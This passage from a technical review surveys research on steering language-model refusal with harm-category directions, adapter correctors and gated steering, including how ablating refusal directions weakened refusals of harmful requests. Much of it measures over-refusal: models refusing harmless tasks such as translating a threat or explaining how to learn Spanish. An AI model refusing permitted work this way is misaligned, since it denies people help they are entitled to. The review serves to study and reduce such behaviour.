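None of the main results for these shared subspaces is broken down into threats, slurs, profanity and harassment. Uppaal and colleagues come closest, with a separate test of Mistral 7B on 19 kinds of harmful request. GPT-4o Mini, used as a judge, rated the edited model's answers above the original's in 70% of comparisons for insulting behaviour, 82% for discrimination, 80% for violence and 56% for mental manipulation. The judge scored helpfulness and detail as well as harmlessness, so the percentages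 do not measure how much abuse the edit removed. The test also did not compare the edit with one made for a single kind of harm.

In some of the GloSS paper's own tests, a much simpler method, in which the model checks its output and tries again if the text is toxic, did about as well as GloSS. On Qwen3 8B, it reduced toxicity to 24%, compared with 25% for GloSS, and left perplexity almost unchanged. The method takes extra computing time, but an operator could in principle ask the model to check for threats and ignore swearing, without finding an internal direction for either.

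### Separate correctors and a router

Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, let the model write a reply and then rewrite it if it is harmful. They use adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. An adapter replaces a weight matrix *W*₀ with

*W* = *W*₀ + *AB*

where *A* and *B* are much smaller matrices and the only ones that training changes. There are six adapters, for profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour, violence and general harm. A seventh, the router, reads the reply and either chooses one of the six or passes the reply through as harmless.

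This gives an operator roughly the control that the fiction service wants. The service could leave out the profanity adapter and keep the violence adapter, with a little retraining of the router. However, the categories do not quite match its needs. The definitions that the researchers gave to comparison models put threats under violence, along with any content that promotes or describes physical harm, so a fight scene would also count as violence. The definition of profanity explicitly excludes slurs, which would have to go under social bias, a category defined by prejudice rather than by particular words. There is no category for harassment.

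The researchers built the system on two Granite 3.3 models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, and tested it on three safety datasets. The router's F1 score was above 80% on all three. Most of the general-purpose models they compared it with did worse, although a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model was about as good on two of them.

That F1 score is an average weighted by the number of examples in each category. If profanity made up 2% of the examples, the router could miss every case and lose only about two points. The researchers did weight categories in inverse proportion to their size during training. They give no table of which categories the router confuses, so it is hard to know how often it labels a threat as profanity or the reverse. The reference labels came from another model, Granite Guardian, so the router's accuracy measures its agreement with that model.

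The corrections give some indirect evidence about routing. Two language models, a Llama and a Mixtral, judged whether each rewritten reply was better than the original. The table shows how often each judge preferred the rewrite on the SafeRLHF dataset, for the 2-billion-parameter model. Each cell lists the Llama figure first.

| Harm | No adapter | Matching adapter | Router and adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
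| Profanity | 100% / 88% | 100% / 85% | 91% / 86% |
| Sexual content | 93% / 79% | 93% / 83% | 76% / 79% |
| Social bias | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 94% / 94% |
| Unethical behaviour | 99% / 99% | 100% / 99% | 93% / 94% |
| Violence | 100% / 99% | 100% / 99% | 95% / 95% |
| General harm | 100% / 99% | 99% / 97% | 99% / 96% |

Specialised adapters made little difference here. The same model without an adapter did almost as well or better in every category, except that it scored a few points lower on sexual content with one judge. The full system often did slightly worse than either, presumably because the router sometimes chose the wrong adapter or let a harmful reply through. Routing lowered performance on profanity more on another dataset, BeaverTails, where the 8-billion-parameter model's rewrites won 93% of comparisons when it used the matching adapter and 71% when it used the router,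 according to the Llama judge. On the third dataset, HarmfulQA, routing lowered performance very little.

The no-adapter column is the closest test of a single corrector, since one unmodified model handles every category. Training one adapter on all six harms would have been a fairer comparison, but Campbell and colleagues did not do this. They did train the router and all six adapters together from scratch, so the adapters had no separate training in their own categories. With the smaller model on SafeRLHF, this did worse than separately trained adapters in five of the six categories according to the Llama judge, and in all six according to the Mixtral judge. Separate training therefore seems to help in a system with several correctors, but this result does not establish that a system needs more than one.

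The router also chooses only one adapter per reply. If a reply contains a threat with a swear word and the router picks the profanity adapter, that adapter could remove the swearing and leave the threat. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that real replies often contain more than one harm, but they leave combining adapters to future work. The fiction service would avoid this mistake by leaving out the profanity adapter, provided the retrained router classified the reply as a threat rather than as ordinary swearing.

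## Experiments on steering refusal with directions from different categories

An operator can also block a kind of harm by making the model refuse the requests that would produce it. The fiction service might steer the model to refuse requests for real threats without making it refuse requests for swearing. Current evidence suggests that category directions are poorly suited to this kind of selective refusal. Joad and colleagues steered three models with refusal directions from eleven categories, including hate speech and help with crime. Nearly all of the directions increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

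### Eleven refusal directions

Four of the eleven categories come from SorryBench, a set of requests that a model should decline. They cover hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice. Two more cover harmful requests in general. Another four cover reasons other than harm for not simply answering a request: it is incomplete, it is too ambiguous, it is beyond the model's abilities or it treats the model as a person. The last category comes from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal. The direction for this category seems to contrast unsafe prompts with safe ones, so it may reveal little about over-refusal. No category is specifically for threats, profanity or harassment.

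Each direction is a difference in means, measured just before the model starts its reply. Joad and colleagues used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, and they give the cosines for Gemma. Some pairs were close to perpendicular, but the harm categories were much closer to each other than the typical 0.4 to 0.6 suggests:

| Category | Cosine with hate speech | Cosine with crime |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.92 | 1 |
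| Inappropriate topics | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Professional advice | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Too ambiguous | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Treats the model as a person | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Incomplete | 0.42 | 0.40 |

All of these directions use harmless prompts from the same pool, so equally spaced categories would have cosines of 0.5 (see the triangle argument in the section on measurements). The values in the lower half of the table are therefore about what we would expect from categories with no special connection. The cosine of 0.92 between hate speech and crime is far higher, but still below the 0.99 that Joad and colleagues found between directions from different samples of crime prompts, so the two categories are close but probably not identical.

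A clustering algorithm divided the eleven directions into two groups. One group contained the directions for harmful requests, professional advice and XSTest, and the other contained those for the four categories of requests that are unanswerable for other reasons. The groups did not simply follow the source datasets, since the direction for CoCoNot's harmful requests was in the first group and those for its other categories were in the second.

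Joad and colleagues also checked whether the directions only reflected the topics of the prompts. They had a language model label each prompt's subject and found that every category covered many subjects. They then rewrote prompts to change the kind of refusal they should produce while keeping the subject. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, the resulting direction increased the number of refusals based on inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two other rewrites had no such effect, and three produced small changes. The directions therefore seem to capture something about the reason for refusing, though not equally well for every reason.

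Other measurements show less overlap between harms. *Experiments on refusal shape in LLMs* also compares directions for five kinds of harmful request in Llama 2 7B. Weapons and cybercrime had a cosine of 0.63, and self-harm, privacy and fraud had cosines of 0.71 to 0.79 with each other, but the cosines between the two groups were only 0.32 to 0.37. Each direction came from 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts, with separate harmless prompts for each category. Each also came from the layer between 10 and 12 that worked best for its category, and comparing vectors from different layers can make them look less alike. The post does not test whether a direction for one harm affects refusals of another.

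### Steering below the ceiling

Joad and colleagues tested the directions on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The unsteered model had refused half of each set, so steering could raise or lower both correct refusals and over-refusals. They added each direction in turn and used a classifier, WildGuard, to judge whether the model refused. On a separate set of replies, WildGuard matched the human consensus 96% of the time.

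At the steering strengths used for the main results, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless prompts. Most results for Llama and Qwen were similar. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which left Qwen's refusal rates at about 50%.

These results can't show that the directions have the same effect, because a model that refuses nearly everything will score close to 100% on both measures whichever direction caused it. The results at lower strengths are more informative. This table gives Gemma's refusal rate for harmful prompts, followed by its rate for harmless ones:

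| Direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 94% / 22% | 98% / 65% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Crime | 95% / 22% | 98% / 66% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Inappropriate topics | 93% / 21% | 99% / 60% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 100% |
| Professional advice | 94% / 29% | 98% / 82% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Treats the model as a person | 95% / 24% | 95% / 38% | 100% / 66% | 100% / 97% |
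| Beyond the model's abilities | 89% / 22% | 91% / 38% | 95% / 69% | 99% / 96% |
| Incomplete | 94% / 20% | 92% / 38% | 94% / 47% | 98% / 88% |

The hate-speech and crime directions gave nearly identical results at every strength, so their similarity is not just a ceiling effect. The directions unrelated to harm were weaker, causing far fewer over-refusals than the harm directions at strength 30. But when the direction for treating the model as a person was applied at strength 60, both rates were almost the same as those for hate speech at 30. On Gemma, then, much of the difference between directions is in how strongly each one increases refusal.

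Gemma refused at least 89% of harmful prompts even at the lowest steering strength, so the table mostly compares over-refusal. The low-strength figures also fit poorly with a starting over-refusal rate of 50%, because a weak push towards refusal would have had to cut over-refusal by about half. Comparing directions at the same strength is therefore safer than working out how much each one changed the model.

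In Llama, the directions differ more clearly in selectivity at low strengths. Without steering, the model refused 44% of harmful prompts and 26% of harmless ones. At a strength of 1, the seven directions in the harm group raised correct refusals by 12 to 16 percentage points and over-refusals by 4 to 7. The four other directions raised correct refusals by only 2 to 11 points, with a similar rise in over-refusals. With 100 prompts of each type, some of these gaps could be chance, and the accuracy figures published alongside the rates are higher than the rates imply. Even so, the results are some evidence that the directions don't all have the same tradeoff between correct refusals and over-refusals. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the near-identical results in their main tables come from high strengths, and that the directions' results differ at moderate strengths.

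The experiment tested all of the directions on the same mixed set of prompts, and the steering results give only overall refusal rates, so they don't show whether a category direction is selective within harmful requests. The hate-speech direction, for example, might raise refusals of hateful requests more than refusals of requests about crime. But at strength 30 it made Gemma refuse 65% of harmless prompts, so at that strength it would be a poor way to block only one category. The fiction service would do better to use a separate detector for threats and steer only when the detector finds one. A general refusal direction might then work as well as a category direction.

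### Shared features in different proportions

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to investigate why distinct directions behave so similarly. They gave each feature *j* a score for each category:

Δ_j = *f*_j(refused) − *f*_j(answered)

Here *f*_j(refused) is the share of correctly refused prompts on which the feature is active, and *f*_j(answered) is the share of harmless, correctly answered prompts on which it is active. A feature that is active on 80% of the refused prompts and 10% of the answered ones scores 0.7. For each category, they averaged the directions of the ten highest-scoring features and steered with the result.

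At high strengths, steering with the category features again raised correct refusals and over-refusals together, while random features had much weaker effects. At moderate strength, the categories differed. On Gemma, which started at 50% for both rates, the inappropriate-topics features raised correct refusals to 77% and left over-refusals at 49%. The crime features raised correct refusals to 79% and over-refusals to 59%, and the features for requests beyond the model's abilities had little effect on either rate. This is another sign that strong steering hides differences between categories, but one result on 200 prompts is not enough to establish that inappropriate topics have an unusually selective direction.

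To see how much the categories had in common, Joad and colleagues listed the 1,000 highest-scoring of 16,384 features for each one. They report that about 880 features appeared in all eleven lists at each of the three layers they examined. But their pairwise counts show that two of the lists share only 731 features at the last of those layers, so no more than 731 can appear in all eleven there. That is still far more than the roughly 61 features two random lists would share.

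The length of the lists may also inflate the overlap. If fewer than 1,000 features fire more often on refused prompts, features whose firing rate doesn't differ fill the remaining places, and the same ones could end up in every list. The steering experiments avoid this problem because they use only ten features per category.

A "tail" of features outside the core appears in only one or a few lists. Some relate to the style of a refusal, such as a short claim not to understand. Others relate to a subject. GPT-4 labeled the hate-speech features by reading the prompts that activated them most strongly, and its labels included "Platformed harassment and veiled threats" and "Anonymous threats and smears". These features are the closest thing in Joad and colleagues' results to separate representations of threats and harassment. But Joad and colleagues did not report steering with them individually,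 and the labels are unreliable. One feature got a label about missing attachments from one set of prompts and a label about malware and doxxing from another.

The core and tail could explain why the directions differ but have similar effects. Two directions may contain the same refusal-promoting features in different proportions and still raise refusal equally, like the two perpendicular pushes in the section on measurements. When Joad and colleagues rebuilt the category directions from the top refusal features, the rebuilt directions had average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals.

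Some evidence also suggests that different refusal directions act through the same parts of a model. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compared refusal vectors that three methods had produced at the same layer. The vectors had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the circuits, or connections between model components, that carried their effects overlapped by roughly 90%. A circuit identified with one vector also carried most of the effect of the others, while a random circuit twice as large carried less than 10%. The vectors differed in how they were made, not in the harm they represented, so this only suggests how category directions might work. The comparison also covered just two models, with 2 and 3 billion parameters.

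### Why removal gives a different result

Joad and colleagues also removed each direction to see which refusals depended on it. Removing a direction built from a single category usually affected relatively few refusals in a test set drawn from all eleven categories. Removing directions built from a mixture of all the categories affected many more. Removing a general safety direction affected refusals of harmful requests more than refusals of incomplete or impossible ones.

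This is consistent with the steering results, where almost any direction could produce refusals, because adding a direction and removing one are different tests. Suppose a model refuses when two signals add up to more than 1. A harmless request that produces 0.1 of each will be refused if steering adds 1 to either signal. A harmful request that produces 1.2 of each will still be refused if one signal is removed, because the remaining 1.2 is above the threshold. Adding either signal therefore has the same effect, even though removing just one doesn't prevent every refusal.

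The removal results fit a shared component plus category-specific parts better than a single universal direction. However, the gap between single-category and mixed directions may partly reflect how the researchers chose the directions. The summary figures for the mixed direction are the best of several attempts, and the figure for Qwen matches that of a direction built from one general safety dataset. A direction built from well-chosen general safety examples may therefore transfer widely, even if the examples don't cover every category.

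### How many dimensions refusal needs

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions a developer needs to control refusal reliably. They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number *t* for which control improves up to *t* directions and then levels off. It has to do so both when adding the directions strengthens the behaviour and when removing them weakens it. They score control as

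steerability = (1/*n*) Σ *M*(*r*_i) *Q*(*r*_i)

for *n* replies *r*_i. *M* is 1 if the reply shows the intended change and 0 otherwise, and *Q* is 1 if the reply is coherent. Including *Q* matters because a model can stop refusing simply by producing nonsense.

They tested one, two, three and five directions on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. A single direction was enough for refusals of harmful requests, and adding more brought little improvement. Different ways of extracting the direction worked about equally well, so it wasn't unique. The single-direction result agrees with Arditi and colleagues' original finding, and *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) also finds that directions for refusing harmful requests are highly consistent across tasks.

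Refusals in general contexts were harder to control, and even five directions did not control them reliably. To produce these refusals, Wang and colleagues told the models to refuse every request, including harmless ones such as explaining the difference between nuclear fission and fusion. Removing the directions had little effect on Llama, while on Qwen it changed the refusals but also made many replies incoherent. The direction for harmful requests had little effect on these refusals in either model.

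The comparison is imperfect because Wang and colleagues built the directions differently in the two cases. For harmful requests, they compared harmful prompts with harmless ones. For refusals in general, they compared completed replies to the same harmless question and took the activations at the last token. By then the model has finished refusing, so those activations may contain less information about the decision to refuse. Directions built another way might control instructed refusals with fewer dimensions.

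Wang and colleagues also treated all harmful requests as one class, so their result does not help an operator tell threats from other content. The result is also compatible with many refusal directions, because one direction can be sufficient without being the only one.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* shows how many there can be. Its researchers searched for directions by optimisation, rewarding those that controlled refusal and penalising changes to replies on harmless prompts. In every model they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which the directions influenced refusal. A cone is the set of combinations

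*r* = λ₁*b*₁ + … + λ_n*b*_n, with every λ_i ≥ 0

where the *b*_i are perpendicular directions. The weights can't be negative because that could make one direction work against another. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions.

As earlier sections noted, perpendicular directions can still interact in later layers. Here, removing either the usual difference in means or a refusal direction perpendicular to it weakened the other's presence there. The researchers therefore proposed a stricter test, called representational independence. Two directions *u* and *v* pass if, at every layer ℓ tested,

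cos(*h*_ℓ, *u*) = cos(*h*_ℓ^(−*v*), *u*)

and the same holds with *u* and *v* exchanged. Here *h*_ℓ^(−*v*) is the activation at layer ℓ when *v* has been removed throughout the model. Several refusal directions came close to meeting this condition when the researchers optimised for it, although each new one tended to have a weaker effect. A developer could run a similar test on threat and profanity directions.

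None of these independent directions corresponds to a known harm category, since the optimisation used the same target replies for all of them. But the search produced a better tradeoff on XSTest than the difference in means, with more refusals of harmful requests at the same rate of over-refusal. So the tradeoff that Joad and colleagues found may depend partly on how they found directions, and need not be a fixed property of refusal.

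### Changing the wording of a refusal

Steering a model with different refusal directions can have the same effect on its refusal rate but change the reasons it gives for refusing. Joad and colleagues used a language model to sort steered refusals by their stated reason. When they steered Gemma with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, the stated reason was always the model's nature or abilities. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of replies treated the request as unclear. The differences were less consistent on Llama, where the direction for requests that treat the model as a person most often produced refusals based on safety.

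Steering with category directions does not give an operator much control over separate harms. The hate-speech and crime directions both produced mainly safety-based refusals in all three models. Finer labels might reveal differences, but the available results don't show a "hate speech" style of refusal distinct from a "crime" style.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) tested the effect on wording more directly. It compared harmful requests with self-reference requests, which ask about a model's hidden instructions or safety rules. In Gemma 2 9B, the classifier directions for the two categories had a cosine of 0.25. But each category had only ten prompts to fit a direction in 3,584 dimensions, where almost any classifier can separate so few examples perfectly, so the cosine alone is weak evidence that the model represents the two categories differently.

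The main experiment used differences in means instead. Khindkar and Povarova added the harmful-content direction while the model answered ten self-reference prompts that it normally refused or deflected. At the highest strength, the rate of words and phrases such as "harmful", "dangerous" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size gave rates between 1.13 and 2.16, so the size of the added vector alone does not explain the increase.

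With steering, more than 80% of the replies were still refusals, and the text remained coherent. When asked for its exact system prompt, the model originally replied that the information was confidential, but with steering it replied that providing the information would be irresponsible and harmful. The median rate of the listed phrases rose from about 1 to 11, so the effect was not limited to a few prompts. However, the list includes "I cannot provide", so some of the increase comes from more formulaic refusals and not from more talk about harm.

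The reverse intervention had a much weaker effect. Adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests raised the rate of phrases such as "language model" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens, while adding a random direction gave a rate of 0.22. The harmful-content effect also appeared in the smaller Gemma 2 2B, where the rate rose from 1.72 to 6.37, but stronger steering soon made that model's replies incoherent.

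The directions could cause new refusals as well as change the wording of existing ones. In another test, Khindkar and Povarova strengthened sparse autoencoder features on 50 harmless questions. The harmful-content features caused eight refusals and the self-reference features caused seven, while random features caused none in 150 trials. With the harmful-content features strengthened, the model refused to explain how to learn Spanish, calling it "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". With the self-reference features strengthened, the model instead replied that, as a language model, it could not personally learn a language.

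How well the categories stayed separate depended on the layer. At layer 20 of 42, switching off features associated with harmful content raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.85 points on a five-point scale, but raised compliance with self-reference requests by only 0.05. At layer 31, the increases were 0.75 and 0.65. The 0.65 figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 1.35, because it comes from about 20 prompts. Many of the strongest features at layer 31 concerned apologies and safety warnings, so the two increases may be similar because both kinds of refusal use the same late features to produce their wording. Developers who want to keep categories separate may therefore have more success in the middle layers.

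Separate category directions may also be easier to use if a model is deliberately trained to have them. Khindkar and Povarova cite Alagharu and colleagues (2026), who fine-tuned a model with a different refusal token for each category. This produced separable directions that could be used to control several kinds of refusal.

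## Over-refusal: one correction for all cases or one for each kind

Developers can also steer a model away from refusal so that it stops turning down harmless requests. They can apply one correction to every request or a different one to each kind. In the most direct comparison, a correction that depended on the user's task eliminated over-refusal, while a single correction removed only about half of it. But both made the model answer many harmful requests it had previously refused.

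### How pooling makes harmless text look harmful

People often have good reasons to give a model threatening or abusive text. A lawyer may need to translate a death threat, and a researcher may want to classify the sentiment of abusive comments. Suppose that harmful intent moves an activation one unit along a direction *r*, and that sensitive words or topics move it one unit along a perpendicular direction *s*. Most harmful examples have both. If the harmless examples are everyday texts with neither, the difference in means is *r* + *s*. If we score requests by their dot product with *r* + *s*, a politely worded request for help with a poisoning and the lawyer's request both score 1, so no threshold can separate them.

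As with reclaimed and quoted slurs, it helps to include texts with the sensitive words among the harmless examples. If such texts make up a share *q* of those examples, the direction becomes

*w* = *r* + (1 − *q*) *s*

The lawyer's request then scores 1 − *q*, while the request about poisoning still scores 1.

A category direction can have the same flaw. A threat direction computed against everyday text would also respond to the lawyer's request. But pooling tends to make the problem worse, because averaging preserves what the categories share. Suppose four category directions each consist of the same shared part and a remainder of length 1, with the remainders perpendicular to one another. Their average keeps all of the shared part, but its remainder has length 0.5. If the shared part includes sensitive subject matter, the pooled direction depends on that subject matter more heavily than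 each category direction does.

Using one strength setting for every category increases over-refusal, because the setting has to be high enough for the category that the direction represents worst. With the count-weighted direction from the earlier example, a setting that blocked threats would also block a lot of harmless swearing.

There is some evidence that topics alone can trigger refusals. The forum post *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* examines three prompts that Gemma 2 2B answered but came close to refusing. One was about a laboratory experiment and activated a sparse autoencoder feature for infectious disease. Strengthening that feature made the model refuse and give a reason that matched the topic.

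However, a model can judge a prompt harmful without refusing it. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* added each category's remainder, the part perpendicular to general harm, to harmless prompts. In Qwen, the remainder for hate and harassment raised the share of prompts judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals only 1.0% of the time. The remainder for illegal activity raised that share by 5.1 points but caused refusals 7.1% of the time. Adult content caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth of 11 categories in Llama, so a correction designed around one model's over-refusals may not suit another.

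Models may start to confuse toxic and seemingly toxic prompts partly because of their training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* attributes over-refusal to the ambiguous influence of these prompts on what a model learns, and adds a training stage that teaches the model to tell them apart. If that explanation is right, a direction extracted from a model trained without this stage would reflect the confusion, even if a developer chose the examples carefully.

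### Correcting by task

Maskey, Dras and Naseem compared a global correction with a task-specific one in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B five tasks: sentiment analysis, translation, decryption, answering questions from a supplied text, and rephrasing. The text inside the tasks ranged from innocuous to openly harmful. One prompt asked for a French translation of a question about making chlorine gas. The first four tasks count as harmless whatever text they contain, so refusing them is over-refusal. Rephrasing is an exception because making an argument for bombing civilians more persuasive could itself do harm.

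The global correction ablates one direction, the difference between the model's average activations on harmful requests it refused and on harmless requests it answered. The task-specific correction, from earlier work by the same group, steers within the part of the activation space associated with each harmless task.

| | Before | Global correction | Task-specific correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | 55% | 25% | 0% |
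| Correct refusal of harmful requests | 65% | 20% | 30% |
| Suppression ratio | | 0.67 | 1.57 |

The suppression ratio is the fall in over-refusal divided by the fall in correct refusal, both in percentage points. For the global correction it is 30/45, or 0.67, so correct refusal fell more than over-refusal. For the task-specific correction it is 55/35, or 1.57. A ratio above 1 is better, but it does not make a method safe. A method that cut over-refusal from 55% to 0% and correct refusal from 65% to 10% would have a ratio of 1.

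Neither correction would be acceptable for most products. The task-specific one cut the model's refusals of harmful requests by more than half, and the global one cut them by more than two-thirds. Maskey and colleagues recommend using the task-specific method only where the developer has specified the task in advance and is confident that it is harmless.

They attribute the difference to the model organising its activations mainly by task. At layer 12, prompts for the same task clustered together, and over-refused prompts lay inside their own task's cluster, not near the refused harmful requests. At layer 17, the average over-refusal direction had a cosine of 0.41 with the harmful-refusal direction, so ablating the harmful-refusal direction removes only part of the over-refusal direction. The over-refusal directions also differed between tasks.

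The useful division here was by task, not by harm category. The method would apply the same correction to every translation request, whether the request contained a threat, a slur or a question about explosives. Each task's correction is therefore pooled across harm categories.

The experiment also doesn't show that one direction is never enough, because its global direction came from refusals of harmful requests, and it didn't test ablating a single direction computed from over-refused requests. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, extracted a single vector for false refusals, such as refusing to explain how to kill a Python process. Ablating it reduced false refusals while preserving safety, but that safety may be fragile. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff* (2026) compares several steering methods that reduced over-refusal without weakening refusals of ordinary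 harmful queries, and finds that all of them made the model's safety less robust when the type of input changed.

Some of the advantage attributed to task-specific directions may come from the choice of layers. Maskey and colleagues took the global direction from layer 11, but they got their best results by steering several middle and late layers. Steering layer 30 alone cut over-refusal to about 18%, already better than the global correction.

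The evidence is also limited. The main dataset had only 48 over-refusals, 20 from sentiment analysis and 28 from translation, and each steering result comes from a single run. The correct refusals are harder to interpret. They include 32 sentiment analyses and 34 translations, even though refusing those tasks is supposed to count as over-refusal, and the counts by task add up to 104, while the stated total is 75. If some of the "correct" refusals were mistakes, the loss of safety would be smaller than it appears in the table.

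A larger dataset of 3,725 prompts and twelve tasks supports the claim that over-refusal depends on the task. Llama refused 37% of harmless prompts for translation, 28% for sentiment analysis and 24% for picking out keywords, but only 1.6% for labeling parts of speech and 0.5% for shuffling words. The steering comparison did not cover these extra tasks.

Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B showed the same task clusters as Llama but weaker evidence for separate over-refusal directions. In Llama, the best single direction captured 80% of the set of harmful-refusal directions but only 47% of the set of over-refusal directions. The figures were 79% and 75% in Qwen, and 74% and 67% in Gemma. A single correction for over-refusal might therefore work better in those two models than in Llama.

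Sorting requests by task would solve only part of the fiction service's problem. Maskey and colleagues consider refusals defensible in tasks that produce new text, such as continuing a passage, because the output can repeat or extend the harm. Almost every request to the service is of this type, so it would still need to tell a character's threat from one that a user intends to send.

### Refusal tokens and category directions

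Developers can also build category controls into a model during training. In a 2024 technique called refusal tokens, the model learns to begin a refusal with a special token for that type of refusal. It refuses only if the token's probability is above a threshold, which developers can set separately for each category and change without retraining the model.

In *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control*, Alagharu, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a version of Llama 3 8B already trained with such tokens for categories including violence, illegal activity and self-harm. They derived a steering vector for each category from the tokens. Their method steers the model towards refusal if a linear probe classifies the prompt as harmful, and away from refusal otherwise.

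They also tested a version that blends the category directions into one learned operation. It computes a change of the form

*U*(*V*ᵀ*z*)

where *z* is the activation and *U* and *V* are small learned matrices. The developer has only one intervention to control, but its effect still depends on the prompt.

The figures below come from the benchmark tracker Wizwand's *Over-refusal Evaluation on XSTest Safe* (2026) and its pages on XSTest's unsafe prompts, WildGuard's harmless and harmful prompts, and CoCoNot's contrast and original sets. CoCoNot's original set contains requests that a model should not simply carry out, and its contrast set contains similar-looking requests that are fine to answer.

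| Share of prompts refused | Before | Category steering | Blended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, harmless | 28.0% | 3.6% | 5.2% |
| WildGuard, harmless | 9.5% | 1.1% | 3.8% |
| CoCoNot, fine to answer | 11.9% | 1.6% | 7.1% |
| XSTest, harmful | 94.5% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| WildGuard, harmful | 59.0% | 77.2% | 73.9% |
| CoCoNot, should decline | 94.0% | 96.1% | 95.1% |

Both versions reduced over-refusal and increased correct refusal on every benchmark. But when Joad and colleagues added a refusal direction to every prompt, over-refusal and correct refusal rose together, whichever direction they used. The results most likely differ because Alagharu and colleagues' probe lets the method push harmful and harmless prompts in opposite directions.

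Part of the improvement on XSTest comes from a poor starting point. Before steering, the model trained with refusal tokens refused 28% of the harmless prompts, compared with 8.4% for the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct. Category steering still did better than the standard model on all six measures.

The blended version's share of category steering's improvement ranged from 46% on the CoCoNot requests that are fine to answer to 93% on XSTest's harmless prompts. Keeping the directions separate may therefore bring a further gain, although the two versions also differ in other ways. The listed results do not include the most informative control, which would use the same probe to steer with a single general refusal vector.

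Alagharu and colleagues also applied the blended version to other models with the same architecture, without further training. It improved both rates for a DeepSeek model on all three datasets. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, it lowered over-refusal from 11.2% to 5.1% on WildGuard but raised it from 8.4% to 11.2% on XSTest.

These figures are totals for whole benchmarks, so an operator can't use them to determine whether the violence direction controls refusals of violence without also affecting refusals of, say, self-harm. The fiction service would need to know this before using such a control for threats.

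### One refusal direction with a gate

*AlphaSteer* warns that adding a refusal vector indiscriminately makes a model safer but less useful, because the model also refuses harmless prompts. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2025) introduced CAST, a method that adds a gate, which is a rule for when to steer. Steering made the model refuse every kind of prompt without the gate, but mostly harmful ones with it.

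*ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses one refusal vector for all harms. At each layer, the vector is the average activation for harmful prompts that the model refused minus the average for harmful prompts that it answered. Since both sets of prompts are harmful, the effects of sensitive words and topics should largely cancel, as they do in the earlier calculation when *q* is 1. Most of the harmfulness signal should cancel too, leaving mainly the difference between refusing and answering.

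The gate averages the prompt's cosine with the refusal vector over all *L* layers:

*s*(*x*) = (1/*L*) Σ cos(*h*_ℓ(*x*), *v*_ℓ)

Here *h*_ℓ(*x*) is the activation for prompt *x* at layer ℓ, and *v*_ℓ is the refusal vector at that layer. The method steers only if *s*(*x*) is above zero. It first steers towards refusal, then gradually shifts towards a second vector that encourages an explanation and a safe alternative. It aims to make refusals more useful, so success means leaving both refusal rates roughly unchanged.

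Kwon and colleagues compared their method with CAST and two other selective methods. AdaSteer adjusts the steering strength to the prompt, and SafeSwitch uses a probe to decide when to promote refusal. The table shows the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that each model answered and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Method | Llama: XSTest answered | Llama: maths | Qwen: XSTest answered | Qwen: maths |
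|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 93.6% | 74.6% | 96.8% | 82.9% |
| CAST | 87.6% | 0.4% | 93.2% | 1.1% |
| AdaSteer | 94.4% | 71.8% | 90.4% | 7.4% |
| SafeSwitch | 78.8% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 82.1% |
| ALTSTEER | 93.6% | 74.3% | 95.2% | 83.2% |

ALTSTEER left over-refusal unchanged in Llama and raised it by 1.6 percentage points in Qwen. It changed the refusal rate for harmful requests by at most two points on each of four benchmarks. So a single direction need not cause much over-refusal if the gate is good.

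A gate alone doesn't prevent over-refusal, however. CAST almost completely stopped the models from solving maths problems, because it classified many of them as harmful using a threshold chosen on other data. Kwon and colleagues ran these comparisons themselves, and a developer who tuned CAST for maths would probably get better results. But an operator can't tune a gate for every kind of prompt users might send.

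Precision and recall allow a rough estimate of how much over-refusal a gate could cause. Recall is the share of harmful prompts on which the gate fires, and precision is the share of its firings that are correct. In Qwen, a gate based on a single layer fired on essentially every prompt, so its precision of 0.394 means that about 39% of the test prompts were harmful. Given that share, the gate that averages all layers in Llama, with a precision of 0.959 and a recall of 0.765, must have fired on about 2% of the harmless prompts, compared with about 20% for Llama's single-layer gate.

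Over-refusal could rise by no more than those percentages, whichever direction the developer used, even if steering made the model refuse every harmless prompt it was applied to. The rates would probably be higher on borderline prompts like those in XSTest. The more cautious gate also missed nearly a quarter of the harmful prompts. That matters little for ALTSTEER when the unsteered model already refuses them, but it would be a serious weakness if steering were the main safeguard.

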